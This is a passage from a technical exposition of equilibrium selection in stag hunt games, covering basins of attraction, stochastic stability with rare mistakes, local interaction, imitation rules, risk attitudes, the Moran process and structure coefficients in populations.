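In the hare-favouring game with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the first population contributes −0.17 and the second +0.60, so E is 0.43. The outcome is therefore stag, even though the second population's share of stag hunters falls at first. A simpler test that requires both populations to be above x* would miss this case.

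For games with more actions, the payoffs give only a lower bound on how fast the target action gains on the other actions. Hirota builds E from these bounds. The populations are still guaranteed to reach the target if E is positive, but they may or may not reach it if E is negative.

In games with more actions, the test misses a larger share of the starting points that lead to the target equilibrium. Hirota generated 100 random games for each number of actions from two to six, chose one stable pure equilibrium as the target in each, and drew 2,000 starting points per game. With two actions, the test identified every starting point that led to the target. With three, the target's basin covered 83 per cent of the starting points on average, and the basic test certified 48 per cent. With four, the figures were 68 and 7 per cent, and with six, 57 and 0.1 per cent. Varying the test's settings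 and accepting a positive result from any of 16 versions raised the certified figure to 55 per cent for three actions and 14 per cent for four.

The test is still useful during a simulation, since every path that leads to the target eventually enters the region where E is positive. With four to six actions, the median path entered this region in about 70 per cent of the time it took to pass the simpler test. For the combination of 16 versions, the figure was about 40 per cent. One can therefore stop the simulation earlier and still know where the path leads.

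### Three hunters

With three players, risk dominance can fail to predict the larger basin even in a single population with equal roles. Suppose a hare is always worth 3. A stag hunter gets 7 if all three hunt stag, 2 if only one partner joins her, and nothing if she hunts alone. The payoff from stag minus the payoff from hare is therefore 4, −1 or −3 when two, one or none of her partners hunt stag. These differences come from an example in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* (Bukowski and Miękisz, 2018).

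If partners are drawn from a population with a share x of stag hunters, stag pays better when

4x² − 2x(1 − x) − 3(1 − x)² > 0,

which requires x to be above 0.535. Hare thus has the slightly larger basin. An evenly divided population moves to all hare.

Harsanyi and Selten's procedure nevertheless selects stag. Each hunter first assumes that her partners will both hunt stag if stag is the solution, which has unknown probability z, and will otherwise both hunt hare. She hunts stag if 4z > 3(1 − z), or z > 3/7. If every value of z is equally likely, she hunts stag with probability 4/7, or 0.571. Hunters then expect each partner to hunt stag independently with that probability, which makes stag the better choice because 0.571 is above the threshold of 0.535.

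The first step leaves out the case where the partners choose differently. Stag does badly in that case, so the procedure starts with more optimistic beliefs than a coin flip would give. This can't happen with two players, because each has only one partner. Bukowski and Miękisz prove that if stag has a lower payoff than hare when the partners choose differently, a larger basin for stag implies that stag is risk-dominant, but stag can be risk-dominant without having the larger basin.

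The gap can become very wide in larger groups. If the hunt needs all n hunters and a hare is worth a fraction h of a stag share, stag pays better when x, the share of stag hunters in the population, raised to the power n − 1 is above h. Stag therefore has the larger basin only if h is below (1/2) to the power n − 1. For three hunters this limit is 0.25, compared with 0.38 for risk dominance and 0.33 for the global game. For ten hunters it is 0.002, compared with 0.18 and 0.10. If a hare were worth one per cent of a stag share, stag would be risk-dominant in the ten-person hunt, but it would pay better only if more than about 60 per cent of the population hunted stag.

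### More than two actions

Adding actions makes basins harder to calculate. With two actions, stag's basin in a single population has size a/(a + b). For a game with three stable strategies, *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game* (2014) estimates the basins by running the replicator equation from a grid of starting points spaced 1/200 apart.

Adding actions can also make the outcome depend much more on the learning rule, as Golman and Page show with a family of three-action games. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and N is a large number.

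| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1 | −N | −1/N |
| **Action 2** | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone choosing action 1 and everyone choosing action 2 are both stable outcomes. When N = 5 and the population is divided equally between the three actions, action 1 earns −1.4 on average, action 2 earns about −39.7, and action 3 earns 0.

Under best-response dynamics, the population moves towards action 3 while the shares playing the other two actions shrink in proportion. Action 2 does badly only because some players still choose action 1. Once fewer than 1.6 per cent of players choose action 1, action 2 has a higher payoff than action 3, and the population moves to action 2 and stays there.

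Under the replicator equation, an action grows when its payoff is above average, even if another action pays more. The average at the start is about −13.7, so action 1 grows along with action 3. Action 1 does worst against players who choose action 2, but their share falls sharply, and eventually everyone chooses action 1. Golman and Page prove that, as N increases, the share of starting points from which the two rules lead to the same outcome approaches zero.

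Games with three actions do not always produce this result. In a coordination game that Haruvy and Stahl used in experiments, Golman and Page find that the rules lead to different equilibria from only a small fraction of starting points. *Learning by replicator and best-response* (2016) gives conditions under which the basins coincide exactly. Golman and Page show that the overlap can vanish only if an equilibrium that remains robustly stable as the payoffs change is almost never the best reply at the start. The population therefore first moves towards something else, which gives its paths under the different rules time to diverge.

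Golman and Page admit that their three-action games are unlikely to occur in practice. They also give a stag hunt with two extra actions, predatory and naive. A predatory player takes N² from a naive one, and both earn nothing in any other pairing. Hare always earns 2. Stag earns N + 1 if the partner also hunts stag and 1 otherwise.

With N = 10 and a quarter of the population choosing each action, hare earns 2, stag 3.5, predation 25 and the naive action −25. Best-response learners all start switching to predation. By the time too few naive players remain for predation to be worthwhile, stag hunters have become so rare that stag earns only 1.2. Hare is now the best reply, and everyone ends up hunting hare. Under the replicator equation, the predators' gains and the naive players' losses cancel in the average payoff, which is about 1.4. Stag earns more than that from the start, and its share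 keeps growing until everyone hunts stag. If stag and hare were the only actions, a population would need just over 10 per cent stag hunters for everyone to end up hunting stag under either rule.

Golman and Page (2010), in *Individual and cultural learning in stag hunt games with multiple actions*, find a similar contrast in a wider class of games, where predators can undermine some forms of cooperation. The efficient equilibria have much larger basins when players learn culturally, by copying success, than when each acts on beliefs about the others. Mixing two learning rules does not always give a result in between. Golman constructs a five-action game in which the replicator equation leads to one equilibrium from almost every starting point, copying only the best-paid action leads to another, and any mixture of the two rules leads to a third.

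The four-action result does not depend on all stag paying more than all hare. If N = 10 and 10 is subtracted from every payoff a player gets against a stag hunter, each player gets 1 when everyone hunts stag and 2 when everyone hunts hare. The replicator equation still takes the evenly divided population to all stag.

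## Rare mistakes and the long run

Under the rules in the previous section, a population that reaches all stag or all hare stays there, so the outcome depends on where it started. But people sometimes choose badly, experiment, or join a group without knowing its habits. If enough hunters do so, the population can cross the threshold x* into the other basin of attraction. Crossings may be extremely rare, but they eventually happen, usually more easily in one direction than in the other. In the long run, the starting point stops mattering, and we can ask what share of its time the population spends at each equilibrium.

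Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed this approach in 1990. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob used it to choose between the equilibria of coordination games, as did Young in a paper of his own. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys the work that followed.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose there are 100 hunters, and from time to time one of them reconsiders her action. She chooses the best reply to the population's current mix of actions with probability 1 − ε, and chooses the other action by mistake with probability ε. As long as ε is above zero, the population can get from any state to any other, and the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share does not approach zero as ε approaches zero.

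In the hare-favouring example, stag is the best reply when more than two thirds of the population hunt it. If everyone starts by hunting hare, 67 hunters must choose stag by mistake before it becomes the best reply, whereas if everyone starts by hunting stag, 34 mistakes are enough to make hare the best reply. Each further mistake multiplies the probability of the sequence by roughly ε, so when ε is tiny, a sequence of 34 mistakes is far more likely than one of 67. Only hare is therefore stochastically stable.

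When hunters reconsider one at a time, the ratio has an exact formula. The time spent at all stag, divided by the time spent at all hare, is

(ε/(1 − ε))³³,

where 33 is the difference between the two counts. With ε = 0.1, the population spends about 3 × 10³¹ times as long at all hare. With only ten hunters, the counts are 7 and 4, and the factor is 9³, or 729.

In the stag-favouring example, leaving the hare equilibrium takes 25 mistakes and leaving the stag equilibrium takes 75, so stag is stochastically stable. In the balanced example, leaving either equilibrium takes 50 mistakes. The population then spends equal time at each, and both are stochastically stable.

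Kandori, Mailath and Rob assumed that hunters respond to the average payoffs in the whole population. In Young's model, each hunter sees only a sample of recent choices and picks the best reply to it. If the sample contains ten choices, seven mistaken stag choices in a row can be enough to move the population from all hare to all stag, and four mistaken hare choices can be enough to move it back, because a later hunter might happen to see all of them. The number of mistakes needed now depends on the sample size, but which switch needs fewer still depends on whether x* is above or below one half.

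There is a complication in finite populations. Under Kandori, Mailath and Rob's original rule, hunters compare what the two actions are earning at the moment. A stag hunter can't meet herself, so she has one fewer stag hunter among her possible partners than a hare hunter has. If z of the N hunters hunt stag, stag's lead is

[az − b(N − z) − (R − P)] / (N − 1).

The advantage of all stag over all hare, R − P, therefore counts slightly against stag. In the balanced game with 100 hunters, leaving all hare takes 53 mistakes and leaving all stag takes 48, so the long run favours hare instead of producing a tie. Weidenholzer follows a correction by William Sandholm, in which a hunter compares her current payoff with what she would earn after her own switch. R − P then drops out, and both counts are 50 again.

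### When costly mistakes are rarer

The counting method treats all mistakes as equally likely. A hunter who chooses stag when nobody else does is as likely to slip as one for whom the two actions are almost equally good. Under the logit rule, the probability of a mistake that costs a payoff of u is roughly exp(−u/η) when the noise η is small, so expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. (If η doesn't shrink towards zero, the population keeps fluctuating around a mixture of the two actions.)

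The barrier around an equilibrium is now the total payoff that hunters give up on the way out, rather than the number of mistakes. The first hunter to leave all hare loses b. As more hunters choose stag, the loss from each new mistake falls at a steady rate, and it reaches zero at x*. Adding up the losses gives the area of a triangle with height b and base b/(a + b), so the barrier per hunter is

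b²/(2(a + b)).

The barrier around all stag is a²/(2(a + b)) by the same reasoning. The two barriers are also the heights of the potential's two peaks above the valley between them.

We can treat both rules, and many others, in one calculation. Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, describes a rule by its unlikelihood function w. A mistake that costs u has a probability of roughly exp(−w(u)/η). In a single population, the barrier around hare is then

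(1/(a + b)) × the integral of w(u) from 0 to b,

and the barrier around stag is the same expression with the integral running from 0 to a. If w(u) = 1, this gives the share of the population that must make a mistake. If w(u) = u, it gives the logit barriers. Under the probit rule, in which normally distributed errors disturb the payoffs, w(u) = u²/2. In each cell of the table, the first number is the barrier around hare and the second is the barrier around stag. The units differ between columns.

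| Example | Equally likely mistakes | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare-favouring | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.17 | 0.44, 0.06 |
| Balanced | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| Stag-favouring | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.13, 1.13 | 0.04, 1.13 |

Since w is never negative and is above zero for any real loss, the integral over the longer range is always larger. In a large population, every rule of this kind therefore selects the equilibrium with the larger deviation loss, which is the risk-dominant one, and none favours either equilibrium when a = b. In the hare-favouring example, the barrier around hare is two, four and eight times as high as the one around stag under the three rules, so the rule affects how strongly the population prefers hare but not whether it does. *Conventions Revisited* shows that a population can freely mix agents with different choice rules without changing the stochastically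 stable outcome, provided each rule satisfies a certain asymmetry condition.

With two populations, mistakes in either one can start a move from one equilibrium to the other. In the earlier example, the first population hunts stag if more than 60 per cent of the second do, and the second hunts stag if more than 30 per cent of the first do. If each has 100 members and all mistakes are equally likely, 30 mistakes in the first population are enough to leave all hare, because the second population can then switch to stag, and the rest of the first can follow. Leaving all stag takes 40 mistakes in the second population, so the process selects stag. Dividing the second population's payoffs by five changed which equilibrium had the larger basin under the replicator equation, but it has no effect here.

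The population sizes do matter, however, and a formula from Mohammadi and colleagues covers this case. If the first population has 200 members, leaving the all-hare state takes 60 mistakes and leaving the all-stag state still takes 40, so the process selects hare. If the populations are the same size, it selects stag when the two thresholds add up to less than 1, which is Harsanyi and Selten's condition.

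### Two ways to upset the count

In all of these rules, the probability of a mistake depends only on how much payoff it loses. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that the prediction can change if mistakes are more common in some states than in others. Suppose hunters make mistakes with probability ε in hare's basin but only ε³ in stag's. If ε is 0.1, they make a mistake in one choice in ten in hare's basin and one in a thousand in stag's. Leaving stag takes 34 mistakes, so its probability is of the order of ε¹⁰², while the probability of leaving hare is still of the order of ε⁶⁷. Stag is now stochastically stable because leaving it is much less likely than leaving hare when ε is small.

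Such a difference could arise, for example, because hunters who get 5 every day have less desire to experiment than hunters who get 2. Assuming that both experiment equally often rules out one way the better payoff at all stag could help keep a population there.

Weidenholzer also reports an objection from Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong, who argued that adding actions nobody would sensibly choose can change the outcome. Suppose a hunter in the hare-favouring game can also beat a drum. The drummer always gets −1, which is less than she would get from hunting hare. A stag hunter who meets a drummer gets 1,000, and a hare hunter who meets one gets nothing. If one of 100 hare hunters starts drumming by mistake, the average payoff from hunting stag becomes 10, while hare's is just under 2. The others switch to stag, and so does the drummer once she reconsiders. It now takes one mistake instead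 of 67 to move the population from all hare to all stag, but still 34 to move it back.

The example is contrived, but it exposes a real weakness in the method. When mistakes are vanishingly rare, only the route between the equilibria that needs the fewest mistakes matters, and one unusual payoff can reduce that number.

### Waiting times and neighbours

A more practical objection is that the long run can take too long to matter. Suppose all hunters reconsider in every round, each makes a mistake with probability 0.1, and everyone starts out hunting stag in the hare-favouring game. With ten hunters, four must make a mistake in the same round for the population to switch to hare, which takes about 78 rounds on average. With 100 hunters, 34 must do so, which takes about 14 billion rounds. The required share of the population is about the same, but the chance that so many hunters make a mistake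 at once falls exponentially as the population grows.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that when members of a large population meet at random, history largely determines what they do over any realistic period. If such a population starts out hunting stag, it will go on hunting stag, even though hunting hare is the stochastically stable outcome.

Ellison addressed this problem by letting players interact with only a few neighbours. Imagine 100 hunters around a circle, each of whom plays with the hunters on her left and right and chooses the same action against both. In the hare-favouring game, a hunter with one neighbour of each kind earns 2.5 on average from stag and 3 from hare, so she hunts hare. If one hunter in an all-stag circle picks hare by mistake, and a neighbour reconsiders before the first switches back, the neighbour will choose hare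 too. Both will then keep hunting hare, because each has a hare hunter beside her. The stag hunters on either side of the pair then switch, followed by their neighbours, until everyone hunts hare.

Moving from all hare to all stag takes at least 50 mistakes, whereas the reverse takes only one. The circle can be divided into 50 pairs of neighbours. In each pair, the first player to choose stag does so while the other still hunts hare. Hare is then her best reply, so her choice is a mistake.

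The circle selects hare, as random meetings do, but reaches it far sooner. If each hunter makes a mistake once in a hundred rounds, a circle of 100 averages one mistake per round, and a patch that grows by one hunter on each side per round covers the circle in about 50 rounds. A larger circle takes no longer, since it has more places where patches can start. *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) repeats Ellison's comparison for a population of 100, in which a crossing takes 33 mistakes if everyone meets everyone. Halving the rate of mistakes roughly doubles the time the circle needs, but with random meetings it multiplies the time by 2³³, or more than eight billion.

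Stag spreads by the same contagion in the stag-favouring game, where a hunter with one neighbour of each kind does better with stag. In the balanced game the two actions tie for such a hunter, so neither spreads reliably. Ellison's circle therefore solves the problem of waiting times, but it does not make R − P any more important. A population that learns by best replies reaches the risk-dominant outcome faster, even when that outcome is worse for everyone.

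Hunters who can move away from their neighbours may do better. Weidenholzer describes models with several locations, in which a hunter surrounded by hare hunters can leave for a place where people hunt stag. In the hare-favouring game, this raises her payoff from 2 to 5. Locations where people hunt hare empty out, and stag hunting can become the convention. If some hunters are unable to move, the two conventions may coexist.

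### Copying the result of a single match

Stag can also win without anyone choosing where to live. *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) changed two assumptions. Players meet one randomly chosen partner before they reconsider, instead of earning the average payoff against the whole population. They then copy whichever action earned more on average in those matches.

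Suppose 100 hunters are all hunting hare and two of them try stag by mistake. They have a 1 in 99 chance of being paired with each other. If they are, they get 5 each while everyone else gets 2, so everyone who reconsiders copies them. Two mistakes and a lucky pairing can therefore move the population away from hunting hare, but one mistake never can, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing.

Luck can also help hare, but less. Suppose k hunters in an all-stag population choose hare. In the best case for hare, each of them meets a stag hunter and gets 4. The stag hunters then average 5(100 − 2k)/(100 − k), which is below 4 only when k is at least 17. The population therefore needs 17 mistakes to leave stag but only two to leave hare, so stag is stochastically stable although hare is risk-dominant.

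The result changes because stag hunters and hare hunters no longer face the same mix of partners. When the two stag hunters happen to meet, the others compare R directly with P. The diagonal form of this game, with payoffs of 1, 0, 0 and 2, has the same deviation losses, but there the process selects hare, because two hare hunters who meet in an otherwise all-stag population get 2 while the rest get 1. In the balanced game, leaving hare takes two mistakes and leaving stag takes 15, so equal losses no longer produce a tie.

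Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, found limits to this result at both ends of the scale. In a very small population, a single hare hunter can do enough damage to end stag hunting. With four hunters, one of whom switches to hare, her partner gets nothing and the other two get 5 each. The stag hunters average 3.3, less than her 4, and the others copy her. One mistake is then enough to leave stag, while leaving hare still takes two. The general condition for this is

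N < (2R − T − S)/(R − T).

In the hare-favouring example, the limit is 6. If T were 4.9 instead of 4, the limit would be 51, so hare would be stochastically stable in every population of up to 50 hunters.

The other limit keeps the rate of mistakes fixed while the population grows. If hunters reconsider one at a time, a lucky pair of stag hunters persuades only one other hunter before everybody is paired again, and the next pairing will probably be less favourable. In a large population, good and bad luck average out in every round, so the payoffs come close to the averages that Kandori, Mailath and Rob assumed. Miękisz proves that hare then prevails most of the time if the population is large enough and mistakes are rare. Stag prevails instead if the population is fixed above the minimum size and mistakes become ever rarer. Many matches between revisions have the same effect as a large population.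 If everyone reconsiders at once, however, a lucky round can convert the whole population, and stag still prevails in large populations when mistakes are rare enough.

Stochastic stability is therefore a poor guide on its own. Applying Robson and Vega-Redondo's result to a particular group requires knowing its size, how often people make mistakes, how many partners they meet before they reconsider, and whether they reconsider together.

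### Copying when dissatisfied

Binmore and Samuelson found another way a population can come to hunt stag, in which players do earn the average payoff against the whole population. Their players are "muddlers", who learn imperfectly even when nobody makes an outright mistake. When a hunter reconsiders, she adds a random shock to her payoff and compares the total with a fixed aspiration level. If the total falls short, she abandons her action and copies a randomly chosen member of the population. Rarely, she copies wrongly and does the opposite of what that member does.

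For the number of stag hunters to rise by one, a hare hunter must become dissatisfied and copy a stag hunter. For it to fall by one, a stag hunter must become dissatisfied and copy a hare hunter. The chances of finding someone to copy cancel when we compare the two directions over the whole range from all hare to all stag. What remains is the chance of abandoning each action. Let h(x) be the chance that a hare hunter who reconsiders gives up hare when a share x hunt stag, and let s(x) be the corresponding chance for a stag hunter. In a large population, the process selects stag if

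∫ ln h(x) dx > ∫ ln s(x) dx,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the chance of giving up an action in the balanced game is (7 − payoff)/7. As x goes from 0 to 1, h falls from 6/7 to 2/7 and s falls from 1 to 1/7. Both average 4/7, as expected with equal losses. But s is more spread out, so its logarithm has a lower average, and the condition favours stag. With 100 hunters and very rare copying mistakes, the population spends more than a thousand times as long at all stag as at all hare. In Binmore and Samuelson's own example with equal losses, the odds in favour of the better equilibrium grow roughly as (4/3) to the power N.

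The number of hunters who switch depends on the ratio between stag hunters' and hare hunters' chances of being dissatisfied. Adding a constant to one column of the payoff table changes this ratio but not the difference between the payoffs. When everyone hunts stag and is nearly always satisfied, hardly anyone switches. The few hare hunters who appear are dissatisfied far more often, even if their payoff is only slightly lower.

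Stag can therefore win even when its deviation loss is a little smaller than hare's. For stag to win in the hare-favouring game, however, hunters in the all-stag state must be almost perfectly content. Suppose the chance of giving up an action is proportional to L − payoff for some level L above 5. The process selects stag at L = 5.05 and hare at L = 5.1. It switches when hunters in the all-stag state are about 2.5 per cent as likely to give up their action as hunters in the all-hare state. If L is much higher, so that hunters often give up an action whatever its payoff, this ratio responds almost in proportion to the payoff difference, and the process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium.

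Binmore and Samuelson prove that their process selects stag if stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, under a technical condition on the random shocks. They also let learning rules compete. Under some conditions the surviving rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium, but under others the conflict with Kandori, Mailath and Rob's result remains.

Muddling also shortens the wait for a crossing. Once a single copying mistake introduces a new action, dissatisfied hunters can spread it by chance, even when its payoff is lower. In an example with 100 players, where a crossing needs 33 players to change and the mistake rate is 0.001, Binmore and Samuelson put the expected wait at about 3 × 10⁵ periods, compared with 1.7 × 10⁷² in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model. Larger populations still take longer because more hunters have to switch by chance.

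### Attitudes to risk

In the remaining route to stag, hunters still play best replies and make rare mistakes, but they value an uncertain payoff differently. In the model by Mohammadi and colleagues, a stronger taste for risk, β, lowers the threshold x* in all three example games.

They prove that if all mistakes are equally likely and the population is large enough, the process selects stag when this threshold is below one half and hare when it is above. For the hare-favouring game, we can write y for exp(β) and simplify their formula for the threshold to

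x* = (y + 1)/(y⁴ + y + 1).

This equals one half when y⁴ = y + 1, so y ≈ 1.221, or β ≈ 0.20. The table gives the number of mistakes needed in a population of 100.

| β | x* | Mistakes to leave hare | Mistakes to leave stag | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 67 | 34 | hare |
| 0.1 | 0.585 | 59 | 42 | hare |
| 0.2 | 0.4995 | 50 | 51 | stag |
| 0.3 | 0.414 | 42 | 59 | stag |

A hunter with β = 0.2 has a mild taste for risk. If her partner chooses by tossing a coin, hunting stag gives her an even chance of 5 or nothing, which she values at 3.10 although its average is 2.5. Hunting hare gives her an even chance of 4 or 2, which has an average of 3 and which she also values at 3.10. Her taste for risk almost exactly offsets hare's higher average, so the coin-flip test for risk dominance still works if we apply it to the values she places on the gambles.

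The logit rule selects stag only when players have a stronger taste for risk than the equal-mistakes rule requires. With ordinary payoffs, stag's lead rises in a straight line as x increases, and the two rules always select the same equilibrium. With risk-adjusted payoffs the line becomes a curve, so the area under it can favour one equilibrium while the width of the basins favours the other. In the hare-favouring game, the logit rule switches to stag at β of about 0.30. For β between 0.20 and 0.30, a large population ends up mostly at all stag if all mistakes are equally frequent, but mostly at all hare if mistakes that lose more payoff are less frequent.

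In the balanced game the threshold simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(5β)). Any liking for risk breaks the tie in favour of stag, and any dislike breaks it in favour of hare. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, under either rule, selection in a large population switches from hare to stag at a single value of β, unless stag is super-dominant, in which case it is selected at every β.

Their simulations are less informative about the long run than the theorems. They used a different coordination game, in which two populations of 100 prefer different equilibria. Each run started with both populations evenly divided and lasted for 1,500 decisions, with a mistake probability of about 1 in 22,000, so most runs contained no mistakes. As the first population's liking for risk increased, more runs ended near the equilibrium it preferred, and the shift occurred near the point where the mistake counts were equal.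 But those runs started evenly divided and settled into one basin or the other, and almost none lasted long enough for mistakes to move the populations back out.

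## Small populations and networks

In most of the models so far, hunters moved to the action with the higher payoff, apart from rare mistakes. Luck matters more in a small population of animals. A well-fed hunter may die before she breeds, so the action with the lower payoff can spread and even replace the other. Networks matter because they determine which hunters meet and which compete. In both settings, the advantage of all stag over all hare, R − P, can help or hinder the spread of stag.

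### The Moran process

The standard model of this kind of luck is the Moran process, in which the population always has N members. At each step one hunter reproduces, with a probability proportional to her fitness. Her offspring hunts as she does and replaces a randomly chosen member. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, set a hunter's fitness to

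1 − w + w × (her average payoff),

where w is the intensity of selection. At w = 0 payoffs have no effect on who reproduces, and at w = 1 nothing else does.

Without mutation, everyone eventually hunts the same thing. The fixation probability of stag is the chance that a single stag hunter's descendants take over a population of hare hunters. Without selection (w = 0), each of the N members is equally likely to become the ancestor of everyone, so this probability is 1/N. Selection favours stag if its fixation probability is greater than 1/N.

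To calculate it, suppose i members hunt stag and have fitness fᵢ, while the rest hunt hare and have fitness gᵢ. The number of stag hunters rises when a stag hunter's offspring replaces a hare hunter and falls when the reverse happens. Both events need one hunter of each kind, so a fall is gᵢ/fᵢ times as likely as a rise. Let qᵢ be the probability of ending at all stag from i stag hunters. Then

qᵢ₊₁ − qᵢ = (gᵢ/fᵢ)(qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁).

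Since q₀ = 0 and q_N = 1, the differences must add up to 1. The first of them is q₁, the fixation probability, and so

q₁ = 1 / (1 + g₁/f₁ + (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂) + … ),

where the last term is the product of all N − 1 ratios.

### The one-third rule

When selection is weak, gᵢ/fᵢ is approximately 1 − wLᵢ, where Lᵢ is stag's payoff lead when i members hunt stag. L₁ appears in all N − 1 products, L₂ in N − 2 of them, and so on. Ignoring terms in w² and higher, q₁ exceeds 1/N if

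(N − 1)L₁ + (N − 2)L₂ + … + L_{N−1} > 0.

Early leads get more weight because every successful invasion has to pass through the low numbers, and many get no further. In a large population, the lead at share x is (a + b)(x − x*) and its weight is proportional to 1 − x. The sum becomes an integral:

∫ (1 − x)(x − x*) dx = 1/6 − x*/2, from 0 to 1.

This is positive when x* is below 1/3, which means that the deviation loss a is more than twice the deviation loss b. By the same reasoning, selection favours a single hare hunter among stag hunters when x* is above 2/3. If x* is between 1/3 and 2/3, selection opposes a single newcomer of either type.

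For a population of any size, Nowak and colleagues' condition for stag is

R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4).

Applying it to both newcomers in each example gives the following table.

| Example | x* | Selection favours a single stag hunter | Selection favours a single hare hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare-favouring | 2/3 | never | at every population size |
| Balanced | 1/2 | never | in populations of up to 16 |
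| Stag-favouring | 1/4 | in populations of 9 or more | in populations of up to 3 |

Stag does worse in small populations because a hunter who helps her partner also helps one of her few competitors. The hare-favouring game is exactly at the two-thirds limit, so this disadvantage is enough to make the result favour hare.

The same condition applies to repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which can have the structure of a stag hunt. Nowak and colleagues used one-round payoffs of R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 to compare constant defection with tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Over n rounds, the threshold is 1/(2n − 3). Selection favours a single tit-for-tat player if the game lasts on average more than 3 rounds in a large population, or more than 6.75 rounds in a population of four.

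Even when selection favours stag, the advantage can be very small. In the stag-favouring game with 20 hunters and w = 0.01, a lone stag hunter has about a 5.1 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 5 per cent for a neutral newcomer. Nowak and colleagues show that if w instead stays fixed while the population grows, this chance falls to zero in every stag hunt, because selection against the first few stag hunters becomes too strong to overcome by luck. They also found that, for many payoffs, stag's chance relative to 1/N is highest at an intermediate population size.

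### When hunters play only a few games

These calculations assume that each hunter earns her average payoff before anyone reproduces. Sánchez and colleagues dropped this assumption for the balanced game, with payoffs of 6, 0, 5 and 1. In their version of the Moran process, s randomly chosen pairs play, then one hunter reproduces, with probability proportional to her earnings, and all earnings return to zero.

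With few games between births, a slight initial majority of stag hunters is no longer enough for stag hunting to take over. With one game between births (s = 1), everyone in populations of 100 ended up hunting hare unless nearly all hunted stag at the start. A larger population did not remove the effect, since populations of 1,000 ended at all hare from every starting share tested.

The case s = 1 shows why hare gains although a = b. Only the two hunters who have just played have any earnings, so one of them must be the parent. Two stag hunters who have earned 6 each produce one birth between them, and so do two hare hunters who have earned 1 each. If a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 5, so the hare hunter is always the parent. The next birth therefore goes to stag only if both players hunt stag, which has probability x². Since the hunter who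 dies is chosen at random, the number of stag hunters is (1 + x)/x times as likely to fall as to rise, and this ratio is at least 2 for every x. In a large population with j hare hunters, the chance that everyone ends up hunting stag is therefore only about 1 in 2^j.

Only S and T affect this process, so R, P and both deviation losses drop out. In their review, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez derive this for every symmetric two-action game. They also follow a stag hunt with payoffs of 1, 0.01, 0.8 and 0.2, where the threshold is about 0.49. At s = 1, the populations ended up with only hare hunters. It took about 100 games between births for the populations to behave as the replicator equation predicts.

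Hunters in Robson and Vega-Redondo's process also played only one match before reconsidering, but the process favoured stag because everyone played and could compare R with P. With s = 1, only one pair has played, so nobody can make that comparison. The outcome depends on which hunters' results are compared, and playing few games doesn't by itself favour either action.

Hauert and Miękisz isolate this effect in a large population. Each hunter has k partners, and one of them is the hunter with whom she then compares payoffs. When the two hunt differently, the hare hunter has certainly just received T from that match and the stag hunter S. This raises the threshold to

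x* + (T − S) / ((k − 1)(a + b)).

With 11 partners, the threshold is 0.80 in the hare-favouring game, 0.75 in the balanced game and 0.30 in the stag-favouring game. In the balanced game with six or fewer partners, stag has no basin of attraction.

### One number for a population's structure

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, found a single condition that covers well-mixed populations and networks. They added mutation, so that a newborn occasionally takes up a random action and the population never settles for good. Selection favours stag if, averaged over the long run, more than half the population hunts it. When selection is weak, this happens if

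σR + S > T + σP.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the population's structure and size, the mutation rate and the rule by which hunters reproduce or copy each other, but not on the payoffs.

The proof requires few assumptions about the population. If the probabilities of change respond smoothly to payoffs near w = 0, the average share of stag hunters is approximately one half plus w times a weighted sum of the four payoffs. If the rule treats the two actions alike, swapping their names must reverse the sign of this sum. R and P must therefore have weights of equal size and opposite sign, and so must S and T. Dividing by the weight of S leaves σ as the only unknown. A further assumption ensures that this weight isn't negative, since dividing by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

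Rearranging the condition separates the deviation losses from the advantage of all stag:

a − b + (σ − 1)(R − P) > 0.

If σ = 1, this condition is the same as risk dominance. If σ is above 1, the better outcome gets extra weight, and stag can win even when b is larger than a. If σ is below 1, that outcome gets less weight, and stag can lose even when a is larger than b. On the map, where R = 1 and P = 0, the condition is T − S < σ, so changing σ shifts the border but keeps it parallel to the diagonal. On that scale, T − S is 4/3 for the hare-favouring example, 1 for the balanced one and 1/2 for the stag-favouring one.

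For a well-mixed population, we can find σ from the Moran process. When mutations are very rare, the population almost always hunts one thing, and stag predominates if its fixation probability is higher than hare's. The ratio of the two is the product of fᵢ/gᵢ over all mixed states. With weak selection, stag therefore wins if its leads L₁ to L_{N−1} add up to more than zero, this time with equal weights. The sum is N(a − b)/2 − (R − P), which gives

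σ = (N − 2)/N.

For 100 hunters σ is 0.98, and for ten it is 0.8. The balanced game therefore favours hare in every finite well-mixed population, and the stag-favouring game needs more than four hunters before it favours stag. Hare has this advantage because a stag hunter cannot be her own partner, which also broke the tie in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's original model. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) report in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that the σ condition holds in well-mixed populations for many processes at any intensity of selection, so weak selection is assumed here only for convenience.

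### Which neighbours compete

On a network, hunters play with their neighbours, and their offspring settle next to them. Under death–birth updating, a randomly chosen hunter dies and the offspring of one of her neighbours takes her place, with each neighbour's chance proportional to its fitness. The same rule can also describe learning, where a hunter forgets her old habit and copies one of her neighbours.

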